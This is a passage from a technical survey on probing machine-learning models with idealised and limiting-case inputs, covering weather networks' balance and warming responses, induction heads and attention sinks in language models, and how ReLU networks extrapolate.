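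Hakim and Masanam report the mid-latitude experiment for only one width of low, and varying the width would make the test sharper. In theory, a wide low survives because the wind adjusts to the pressure, while a narrow one mostly disappears because the pressure adjusts to the missing wind. The dividing width is of the order of 1,000 km for deep disturbances in the middle latitudes. A network that merely restored typical weather would not be expected to reproduce this change.

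### Other networks

In *Recommendations for comprehensive and independent evaluation of machine learning-based Earth system models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement with past observations is necessary but not sufficient for a climate model, so they recommend idealised cases. They tested a network called SFNO on one such case, a growing wave in a moist, artificial atmosphere outside the network's training range. The network remained stable and gave broadly the expected result after five days.

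*Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Indiana University, repeated and extended Hakim and Masanam's experiments on a set of popular weather networks, with less favourable results. The responses ranged from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible", depending on the test. All the networks moved towards geostrophic balance when given an upper-level low without its wind. But most produced at least one unrealistic feature in the tests of wave growth from an initial or recurrent disturbance.

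This split doesn't surprise me. Balance is visible in almost any training snapshot, but to simulate a growing wave, a network must get the rate of change right step after step, and each error carries over to the next. The thesis also reports fewer grid-shaped artefacts in the Nvidia and Pangu networks, whose designs are specific to the Earth. Some of the failures may therefore reflect how a network divides the globe more than what it learned about the atmosphere.

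Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) extended the method to the sea in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*. Their largest network has 539 million parameters and predicts the atmosphere, waves, surface ocean and sea ice together, without separate components for air and water. They trained it on data from 1993 to 2022. For most marine variables, it stays accurate about a day longer than the centre's physics-based systems. They also report that it remains stable and responds in a physically consistent way when started from strongly perturbed, idealised states.

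Idealised initial conditions are especially important for testing a network of this kind. Strong winds and high waves occur together in the data, so a network could treat each as a sign of the other, although the causation runs mostly from wind to waves. Researchers could test for this by starting the network with high waves under calm air. If it promptly produced a gale, it would have the direction of causation wrong. Ullrich and colleagues argue more generally that causality in these models can and should be tested explicitly.

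In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) examined NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air motion directly and uses a network for the remaining processes. They started the model from the real conditions of 526 winter storms that formed over the western North Pacific between 1979 and 2020, then averaged the results. Over four days, the pattern of 500 hPa heights kept a correlation above 0.8 with observations, but by day three the storms were 50 to 63 per cent too large and intense. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the winds higher up, where a gradient that steers and strengthens storms was about 1.5 times too strong.

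They also tested NeuralGCM's response to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather patterns far away. The model's pattern of heights in the upper atmosphere had a correlation of 0.86 with observations, near the top of the range for physics-based models (0.65 to 0.87). It exaggerated the asymmetry between El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

These results are good, but they are weak evidence about the learned part of NeuralGCM, because the model's equations would enforce geostrophic balance whatever the network had learned. Chen and colleagues suggest switching the network off in future work to separate the two sources of error, which would be an intervention in the sense used earlier.

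### Warmer seas

The most demanding tests raise the temperature of the whole sea surface by a fixed amount. This setting is extreme but not a strict limiting case, because no derivation gives the full answer. Physics-based models still agree on the main features: the air warms about as much as the sea, the land warms more than the ocean, and the tropical upper atmosphere warms most.

Chen and colleagues ran NeuralGCM on 36 years of sea temperatures, raised by 2 °C in one experiment and 4 °C in another. The global average air temperature near the surface rose by 0.97 °C per degree of sea warming in the first and 0.75 °C in the second, where physics-based models give 1.05 °C. Precipitation rose by about 4.1 per cent per degree in NeuralGCM, against 3.4 per cent in the physics-based models. Its southern jet stream moved towards the equator, whereas in the physics-based models the jet moves towards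 the pole.

NeuralGCM cooled the tropical air around the base of the stratosphere far too much. In the training data, the lower atmosphere warms over the years while the stratosphere cools. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss cause most of that cooling, but neither was an input to the model. Chen and colleagues think the network probably learned the correlation between the warming and the cooling, and that cooling in response to a warmer sea alone is likely nonphysical.

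*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gave the same kind of test to eight models from six groups. The models were trained on ERA5, nominally for 1979 to 2014, and took sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs, but not carbon dioxide. Each group ran five simulations per experiment. Most models had smaller errors on the historical climate than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4, but the comparison favours them because ERA5 was both their training data and the reference.

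The models responded differently to warmer seas. NeuralGCM-HRD, a version of NeuralGCM with finer output, and DLESyM came fairly close to GFDL-CM4. In three other models the land cooled, which is physically implausible. Henn and colleagues considered whether the cause might be how developers fill in sea temperature over land, where it has no value. The table shows the land response for each way of filling the gap.

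| Model | Sea-temperature input over land | Land response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Separate land values | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the ocean and warmed with it | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fixed values, not warmed | Warms, without the extra land warming |
| cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Fixed values, not warmed | Cools |
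| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Separate land values | Cools |

Henn and colleagues say the filling can't be the whole explanation, because models that use the same filling behave differently. It may still contribute, because a network that receives fixed values over land and a sea four degrees warmer gets a land-sea contrast that never occurred in training. Like Henn and colleagues, Zhang and Merlis (2025) found in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* that networks reproduced the change in precipitation better than the warming over land, so a model that passes on one quantity may still fail on the other.

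### Missing physics or extrapolation error?

These failures may reveal nothing about how the networks handle ordinary weather, because a network can give correct results within its training range and wrong ones outside it, as the formula for the larger of two numbers did. Henn and colleagues caution that results for warmer seas may not indicate how useful a model is for climates close to the historical one.

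The usual reply is that physical laws also hold outside the training data. The Coriolis effect is the same in an averaged atmosphere as in a real one, so a network that had learned it as a law should still apply it there. Success far from the training data is therefore good evidence that the network learned the law, since memory is of little help there. Failure is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a network could represent the Coriolis effect correctly and still fail if another part of it, such as one that handles clouds or land, was operating outside the range it was trained on.

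The tests also differ greatly in how far their inputs are from the training data. In the averaged atmosphere, the individual temperatures and winds are ordinary and only their combination is new. In most regions, the sea temperature rarely varies by more than 2 °C from year to year, so a uniform warming of 3 or 4 °C is new. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another series of one-year simulations, with 20 runs at each level of warming. The air warmed by 1.01 °C per degree of sea warming at +1 °C, 0.94 at +2, and 0.89 at both +3 and +4. A graded series like this is more useful than a single extreme test because the response starts to drift before the input leaves the familiar range.

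The form of a failure can also be informative. NeuralGCM's stratospheric cooling resembles a correlation in its training data, whereas errors caused by extrapolation alone might take any form. This suggests that the network relies on the same correlation when it correctly simulates the recent past. Checking years in which the sea warmed but the stratosphere did not cool could test this without any extreme input.

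### Balance inside the network

Beylich and colleagues used the geostrophic limit to study the layers of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. In each network, an encoder converts weather data into activations, a series of processor blocks each add a correction to them, and a decoder converts the result back into weather data. GraphCast has 16 blocks, ArchesWeather 32 and Aurora 48.

The networks represent the same features along different directions at different depths, so the decoder can't directly decode the activations from an early block. Beylich and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each depth. It multiplies the activations by a matrix, which is the same everywhere on the globe, and adds a constant so that they resemble the final activations. The decoder then produces a complete weather map, as if the forecast had stopped at that block.

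For 48 forecasts from 2020, they split these maps into scales above and below about 1,000 km and compared the part of the wind that departs from balance with the balanced part:

r = average size of the unbalanced wind / average size of the geostrophic wind

This ratio should be about equal to the Rossby number, so it should be small only at large scales. At those scales, the ratio at the 500 hPa level was 0.2 or less from the first layers in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather it started at 0.3 and fell to 0.2. At smaller scales it fell by about 30 per cent during processing, to values similar to those in ERA5.

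Beylich and colleagues infer that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast and not a late correction. For GraphCast and ArchesWeather, the balance may instead come from the input. These two networks predict only the change from the current weather, and their final step adds this change to the input. Because the input is real weather and already balanced, the sum would look balanced at first even if the predicted change were not. Aurora predicts the whole state, so its early balance is better evidence. Computing the ratio for the predicted changes alone would settle the question for GraphCast and ArchesWeather.

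The method also shares a weakness with the force readouts in the orbit networks, because it shows what can be decoded from the activations but not what later layers use. Beylich and colleagues add that the translators would miss any feature that one layer represents and another does not, if no linear map connects them. A natural next experiment would combine the two approaches by giving a network Hakim and Masanam's low without wind and decoding every block. Because that input is unbalanced, any balance in the maps would have to come from the network.

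### The missing butterfly effect

Weather networks consistently fail in the limit where the initial difference between two forecasts shrinks towards zero, though this failure seems to help their forecasts. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, so each further halving of a tiny initial error extends the useful forecast by less. Physics-based models reproduce this behaviour, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

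*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed earlier findings by Selz and Craig that weather networks do not reproduce the burst of growth that small differences undergo at small scales in the atmosphere. The networks are still chaotic, but small differences in them grow at a steady exponential rate however small they are.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past by swapping inputs and outputs. A network trained on ERA5 made skilful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead, and the reversed network was skilful up to 6.5 days back. The equations of air motion can't be run backwards like this, because friction smooths out small differences as time runs forward, and reversing the equations amplifies those differences until the calculation fails. The reversed network must therefore get its accuracy from something other than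 solving these equations, and it has the same architecture and training data as the forecasting network.

They attribute both results to the training data, which omit small and fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard simplified system in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step of the simulation showed error growth much like the true system's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

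Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network is skilful for 9.3 days, while its 1-hour network, run on its own, has much more realistic error growth but is skilful for only 2.0 days. Forecast accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the physics, and here the less physical network was the more accurate one. Because the networks differ in this way, a result for one of the four Pangu-Weather networks may not hold for the others. The adjustment experiment used the three with short steps, but forecasters would rely on the 24-hour network for the week ahead.

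Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour network has the true butterfly effect. ERA5 leaves out much small-scale motion, and at the smallest scales the network's forecasts drift further apart than any two real states of the atmosphere could. Part of the rapid growth may therefore be an artefact.

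## Constructed prompts that isolate one ability of a language model

No theory gives the correct next word of an ordinary text the way geostrophic balance gives the wind, but researchers can write prompts for which they know the correct answer. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on the", a language model could predict "mat" because the phrase is common in its training data or because it copies the earlier sentence. The prediction doesn't show which strategy the model used, so researchers simplify the prompt until only one strategy gives the right answer.

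### A random sequence repeated once

Suppose a researcher draws 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats the sequence. In the first half, the model can do no better than guess, so the best achievable loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token) is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Grammar, meaning and word statistics don't help in the second half either, but the model can copy from the first half. Once the repetition has begun, it could predict the remaining tokens with near certainty.

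*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this test to define induction heads, a kind of attention head. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to output it next. On ordinary text, a head that attends to whichever earlier tokens would fit well next could show the same behavior. Random tokens rule this out because none of them fits better than another.

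A single head can't do this. It scores an earlier position from the contents of that position and the current one, and at first a position holds no information about the token to its left. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues could analyse fully, two heads in different layers do it together. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second compares the current token with these records, attends to the position where they match, and copies the token there. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads.

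The table follows both heads through a sequence of three tokens repeated once.

| Position | Token | Record left by the first head | Second head attends to | Predicted next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kite | none | no match | none |
| 2 | nine | kite | no match | none |
| 3 | moss | nine | no match | none |
| 4 | kite | moss | position 2 | nine |
| 5 | nine | kite | position 3 | moss |
| 6 | moss | nine | position 4 | kite |

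At position 4 the current token is "kite". The second head attends to position 2, which holds the record "kite", and copies "nine", the correct next token. At position 6 the head attends to position 4 and predicts "kite", which would start a third copy.

The induction score measures how closely a head follows this pattern. For a sequence r₁ … rₙ and its repetition r′₁ … r′ₙ, it is

S = (1/n) Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

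where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the share of its attention that the head gives to rᵢ₊₁ while the model processes r′ᵢ. For the last token, rₙ₊₁ is the first token of the second copy. If the second head in the table gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the matching positions, its score would be 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would give them 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 and score 0.21.

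Six tokens are therefore too few for a real test. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used 50 random tokens repeated once and averaged the score over 1,000 such sequences. At that length, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores only about 0.014. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports much higher induction scores, from 0.869 to 0.978, in eight small open trained models.

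### What the score leaves open

The score measures where a head attends, but more than one mechanism can produce the same attention. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, the first head finds the earlier "kite" and copies its position number, 1, and the second head attends to the next position. A model can also copy with a low score. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model that learned to copy even though it was trained with a penalty on the usual attention pattern. It read the information from positions one step away.

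Ablation gives better evidence that these heads do the copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance, but its accuracy fell sharply. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

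Removing only the top-scoring head gives less consistent results. In *Reading Without a Reader*, this clearly reduced copying in three models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the same layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, did comparable or greater damage. Redundancy is a likely reason for the weak effects. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a purpose-built copying component copied better and had only four induction heads in the rest of the network.

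### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The proposal counts fuzzier versions of these heads that match similar tokens instead of identical ones. If it is right, copying random tokens is the limiting case of a more general ability, in which the matched tokens are identical.

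"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same short period that induction heads formed. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this difference. The paper also reports heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and, on a text in three languages, attended to the word that the model had to translate next. But it includes no ablations for the large models and calls the evidence there correlational.

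Yin and Steinhardt tested the proposal on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Earlier studies, including *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), described these summaries, which are called function vectors.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and averaged each head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its saved average. The function vector score is

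S = P(correct answer, output replaced) − P(correct answer, shuffled examples only)

averaged over prompts and tasks. A high score means that the head's output alone can restore much of the information that shuffling destroyed.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vector scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. The scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

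This correlation affects the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each fell more than when they ablated random heads, but less than when they ablated function vector heads. When they repeated this but spared the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the effects of ablating the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

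The second experiment shows that large models can learn from examples reasonably well without most of their pure induction heads. It can't show which ability matters in a head that has both, because it leaves such heads intact.

Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, instead depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though less clearly in the larger ones. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Predicting the later parts of a long text often requires repeating names and phrases, whereas answering a new question from ten examples requires working out what the examples have in common.

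In seven models from the Pythia family, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, and these fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. However, some function vector heads never had a high induction score. A direct test of their suggestion would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

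The balance also depends on how developers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with two variants trained on the same text. One variant started with few layers and gained more by duplication, and the other ran one block of layers twice in every pass. Ablating induction heads hurt few-example performance more in both variants than in the ordinary model, while function vector heads remained important.

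Even for copying, the random sequence reveals only one of the routes a model can use. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words made of several tokens and also help to translate single words. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A random sequence has no paraphrase, so a model can only copy it token by token, which is why the test isolates token-level copying and misses the concept-level route.

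### One token repeated many times

Several models drift into unrelated text after enough repetitions of a single word. After a run of "poem", for example, Meta's LLaMA-1 produced a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. Yet this task looks easier still, because every earlier copy of the word is followed by the same word, and an induction head would give the right answer whichever copy it matched.

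*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to attention sinks. In many language models, heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so when there is nothing useful to copy, the weight goes to a token where it does little harm.

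In LLaMA-2, the model studied most closely, the attention sink forms in two stages. Heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. A model can't attend to later positions, so at the first token these heads can only copy from the token itself. This gives the first position a distinctive mark. In the next layer, two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the activations at that position, which cause later heads to attend to it.

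A long run of identical tokens imitates the mark. Suppose that n copies of a token follow k other tokens. If w is the total weight that a first-layer head gives to the other tokens, its output at the last copy is

output = w u + (1 − w) v

where u is the average of what it copies from the other tokens and v is what it copies from the repeated one. Every copy supplies the same v, because in these models the position of a token affects only the attention scores. Those scores are bounded, so w shrinks towards zero as n grows. If all the scores were equal, ten other tokens would have half the weight after ten copies and one per cent after 990. In the limit the output is v, exactly as if the token stood alone at the start of the text. Yona and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the whole transformer.

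In this limit, the model's correct behaviour and its activations are therefore both known, and they conflict. The model should keep repeating the word, but its activations become those it has at the start of a text.

Their measurements are consistent with this account. In LLaMA-2, the first layer's output after 500 copies was close to its output for a single token. The activations at the repeated tokens grew with the number of copies until they were about as large as those at the first token. They reached that size after about 450 copies in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in a version of Llama 3.

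Yona and colleagues then set the responsible neurons to zero, which shrank the activations at both the first token and the repeated ones. To repair the model, they left one of these neurons unchanged at the first token and gave it a normal, non-sink value at every other token. In their published example, the repaired model kept repeating its word. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models.

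The evidence for the internal steps is stronger than the evidence that they cause the divergence, because Yona and colleagues show the repair working on examples but do not measure how often models diverge with and without it. Some tokens, including "dust", formed no sink in LLaMA-2 when repeated. The theorem covers every token in the limit but does not give the number of copies needed. Yona and colleagues also found that their account of the first layer holds only for LLaMA-2, while the sink neurons occur in all four models.

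This failure is better evidence of how a model handles ordinary inputs than the error at a = 1,000 in the network that outputs the larger of two numbers. That error came from a unit that was idle throughout training, whereas the sink mechanism runs at the start of every text and the extreme prompt triggers it in the wrong place.

### A start year ending in 01

A boundary case can also supply the replacement activations for an intervention. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. The smallest version of GPT-2 averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 such prompts.

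To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced activations with those from the same sentence with the start year changed to 1701. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so any change in the output comes from the start year. 1701 is the boundary of the task, where every end year from 02 to 99 is valid. (They avoided 1700 because GPT-2 represents it as a single token.) Suppose a component raises the probability of every year after the start year. With its activation from the 1701 prompt, it also raises the probability of the years from 02 to 32, which are all wrong for a war that began in 1732. An activation from a 1760 prompt would reveal less, because the component would then favour years above 60, which are still valid.

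Hanna and colleagues replaced activations along one path at a time to separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the prompt, and the last four of the network's 12 MLPs. Three of these MLPs raise the probability of later years. In the MLP they examined closely, the ten most important neurons each favoured certain years, and only their sum roughly separated valid years from invalid ones.

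| Parts that received the 1701 prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Everything outside the circuit | 72.7% |
| The circuit | −36.6% |

The score may be negative because GPT-2 favours end years within 15 to 20 years of the start. With activations from the 1701 prompt, it should favour years up to about 1720, which are invalid for most start years. If it instead spread its probability evenly over the years from 02 to 99 whatever the start year, its score would average about zero.

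The comparison has the same limitation as the swap between the capitals of France and Italy. Both sentences call for a year, so the circuit explains how the network responds to 32 instead of 01, but not how it comes to predict a year at all. A different set of components might also pass both tests, so researchers now compare rival circuits on benchmarks.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8 per cent of the performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is the last two digits of the year given, and 88.9 per cent on a sentence about a range of prices. For a list of rising numbers, it recovered only 67.8 per cent until they added one MLP and two heads. GPT-2 also used the circuit for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and predicted numbers larger than YY when the answer should be smaller. Testing only the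 original sentence would have supported the false conclusion that the network compares dates according to the meaning of the sentence.

### Do unnatural prompts change the internal state?

Constructed prompts are often unlike anything in the training data, so a network may process them in an unusual way. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *At the Edge of Understanding* using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They trained a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with a typo in a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost steadily and was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word had a typo.

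Adding typos to questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. With typos in only 5 per cent of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, although its written reasoning suggested it had usually detected the typos.

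*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) seems to report the opposite. In the models studied, unfamiliar inputs produced sparser activations in the final layer, concentrated on fewer dimensions. Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. Suresh and colleagues counted learned features in a middle layer, and an autoencoder trained on familiar text may need many features to approximate an unfamiliar activation, even if that activation occupies few dimensions. The higher count is therefore good evidence that the internal state has changed, but weaker evidence that the network represents more things.

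A sequence of 50 random tokens is much further from normal text than a sentence with a typo, so the model's internal state while processing it probably differs from normal too. This is less of a risk with the 1732 and 1701 prompts because both are ordinary English sentences, but mixing their activations can still produce combinations that neither sentence would.

Researchers can check whether what induction heads do on constructed prompts carries over to natural text by observing the same heads on both. Olsson and colleagues did this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where one head that copied random sequences also helped to predict the recurring names "Dursley" and "Potters" by attending to their earlier appearances. They chose that single head as an illustration. A fuller check would ablate all the high-scoring heads and measure the loss on repeated names and phrases in a large sample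 of ordinary text.

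## Pushing inputs and weights towards infinity

Anyone who has the weights of a network built only from ReLU units can work out on paper how it behaves as its input grows without limit, whereas it takes an experiment to find out what an extreme prompt does to a language model's internal state. The calculation explains why ReLU-only networks extrapolate badly, and it accounts for nearly every error made by one tiny trained network. Researchers have also sent the weights to infinity instead of the input, which simplifies a transformer's attention heads so that each picks out one position or averages several.

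### One formula per region

For a given set of active units, each ReLU simply multiplies its input by one or by zero, so the whole network collapses into a single linear formula,

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V and the constants a depend on the weights, the biases (constants that units add to their weighted sums), and which units are active. Inputs that activate the same units form a region with flat sides, and the network applies one formula throughout it.

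*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that every straight ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and there are only finitely many of them, so the ray must eventually stay in one. From then on, the output changes at a constant rate. For example, along the ray b = 0, the faulty network for the larger of two numbers, b + ReLU(a − b) − 0.3 ReLU(a − 50), outputs a up to a = 50 and 0.7a + 15 beyond that, so it wrongly outputs 715 at a = 1,000.

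Without biases the result is stronger. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) is c times ReLU(z), so multiplying the input by c multiplies the activations in every layer by c, and

f(cx) = c f(x)

Each ray then has a single formula along its whole length. If such a network outputs 3 for the pair (3, 0), it has to output 3,000 for (3,000, 0). An enormous input therefore can't reveal anything about the network that an input of ordinary size in the same direction would not.

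Classifiers turn one score per class into probabilities by the same exponentiate-and-divide step that attention heads use. Far out along a ray, the scores follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit and the top probability approaches 1. Suppose two classes have equal scores at the origin, and one gains 0.5 more than the other per unit of distance. The classifier's confidence is then 62 per cent at distance 1 and 99.3 per cent at distance 10. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes, so high confidence about a remote input is not evidence that the network has recognised anything.

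The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. But the image classifiers that Hein and colleagues trained were still too confident about noise and unrelated pictures. They reduced this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident answers on them. They also showed that a classifier whose units respond to the distance from stored training examples gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples.

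### Fitting a square

The function x² curves upwards for ever, and a ReLU network has to straighten out. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

The network matches x² exactly at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and is off by at most 0.25 in between. At x = 10 it gives 28 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 298 instead of 10,000. More units would improve the fit between −2 and 2, but they wouldn't fix the error outside that range if their kinks all lie inside it. Even a perfect fit that continued in a straight line from x = 2 would have a slope of 4 and reach only 36 at x = 10.

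A network could in principle have kinks far outside its training data and follow the curve for longer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks straighten almost immediately outside their training data. For networks with one hidden layer, in an idealised form of training that assumes infinite width, they proved that the slope along any direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. They then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, with R² above 0.99 every time. Units like the faulty network's ReLU(a − 50) evidently had little influence in these networks.

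The networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots beyond the training range. They succeeded with linear functions, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the errors outside the range became much larger. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this weakness because one formula applies to all inputs, whereas a ReLU network can use a different formula on the side where it has no data.

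They also replaced ReLU with other functions. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a deeper one did not, because squaring a square gives a fourth power. In graph neural networks, building the task's nonlinear step into the architecture helped with harder problems such as finding shortest paths. The standard rule for shortest paths adds a step length to each neighbour's distance and takes the minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the ReLU layers only have to learn the addition, which is linear.

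So an extrapolation test can show what a network has learned only if the architecture allows the network to pass. A ReLU network trained to square numbers between −2 and 2 would fail to output 100 at x = 10 no matter what it had learned about squares in that range. Passing can also reflect a model's design more than its training, as it can in a weather model whose equations enforce geostrophic balance.

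These results concern networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU. Transformers also use attention weights and normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, so they aren't piecewise linear and their activations don't necessarily grow with their inputs.

### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, used behaviour along rays to account for a trained network in full. In January 2026 it released ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each of these networks reads n numbers one at a time and updates d hidden units after each:

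h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + B xₜ)
scores = C hₙ

A has d × d weights, B has d, and C has n × d. There are no biases. The network's answer is the option with the highest of the n scores.

The smallest network in this family has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which makes 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the hidden units, without changing the outputs, so that the weights in B became 1 and −1. Call the units u and v. After the first number they are

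u = ReLU(x₀), v = ReLU(−x₀)

and after the second

u′ = ReLU(−pu + qv + x₁), v′ = ReLU(ru − sv − x₁)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. Given the signs of the weights in C, Δ = βv′ − αu′, where α and β are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

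Since there are no biases, rays from the origin divide the plane of inputs into six wedges, each with its own formula.

| First number | Second number | Active units at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 | above r x₀ | u′ | α(p x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0 | between p x₀ and r x₀ | both | (αp + βr) x₀ − (α + β) x₁ |
| x₀ > 0 | below p x₀ | v′ | β(r x₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0 | above s x₀ | u′ | α(q x₀ − x₁) |
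| x₀ < 0 | between q x₀ and s x₀ | both | (αq + βs) x₀ − (α + β) x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 | below q x₀ | v′ | β(s x₀ − x₁) |

Whenever only one unit is active, Δ has the correct sign, whatever the exact weights. In the top row, for example, x₁ is above r x₀ and so above p x₀, which correctly makes Δ negative. The ties, where x₀ = x₁, run through the two wedges where both units are active. In these wedges, the network is perfect only if αp + βr and αq + βs both equal α + β. Training brought both sums to within about 1 part in 2,048 of α + β.

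The error rate follows from this mismatch. The network's dividing line is off from the line of ties by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, once for positive numbers and once for negative ones, so the two slivers between the lines together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws each input number independently from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction equally likely. The share of inputs that fall in the slivers is therefore 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that the measured error rate is very close to this.

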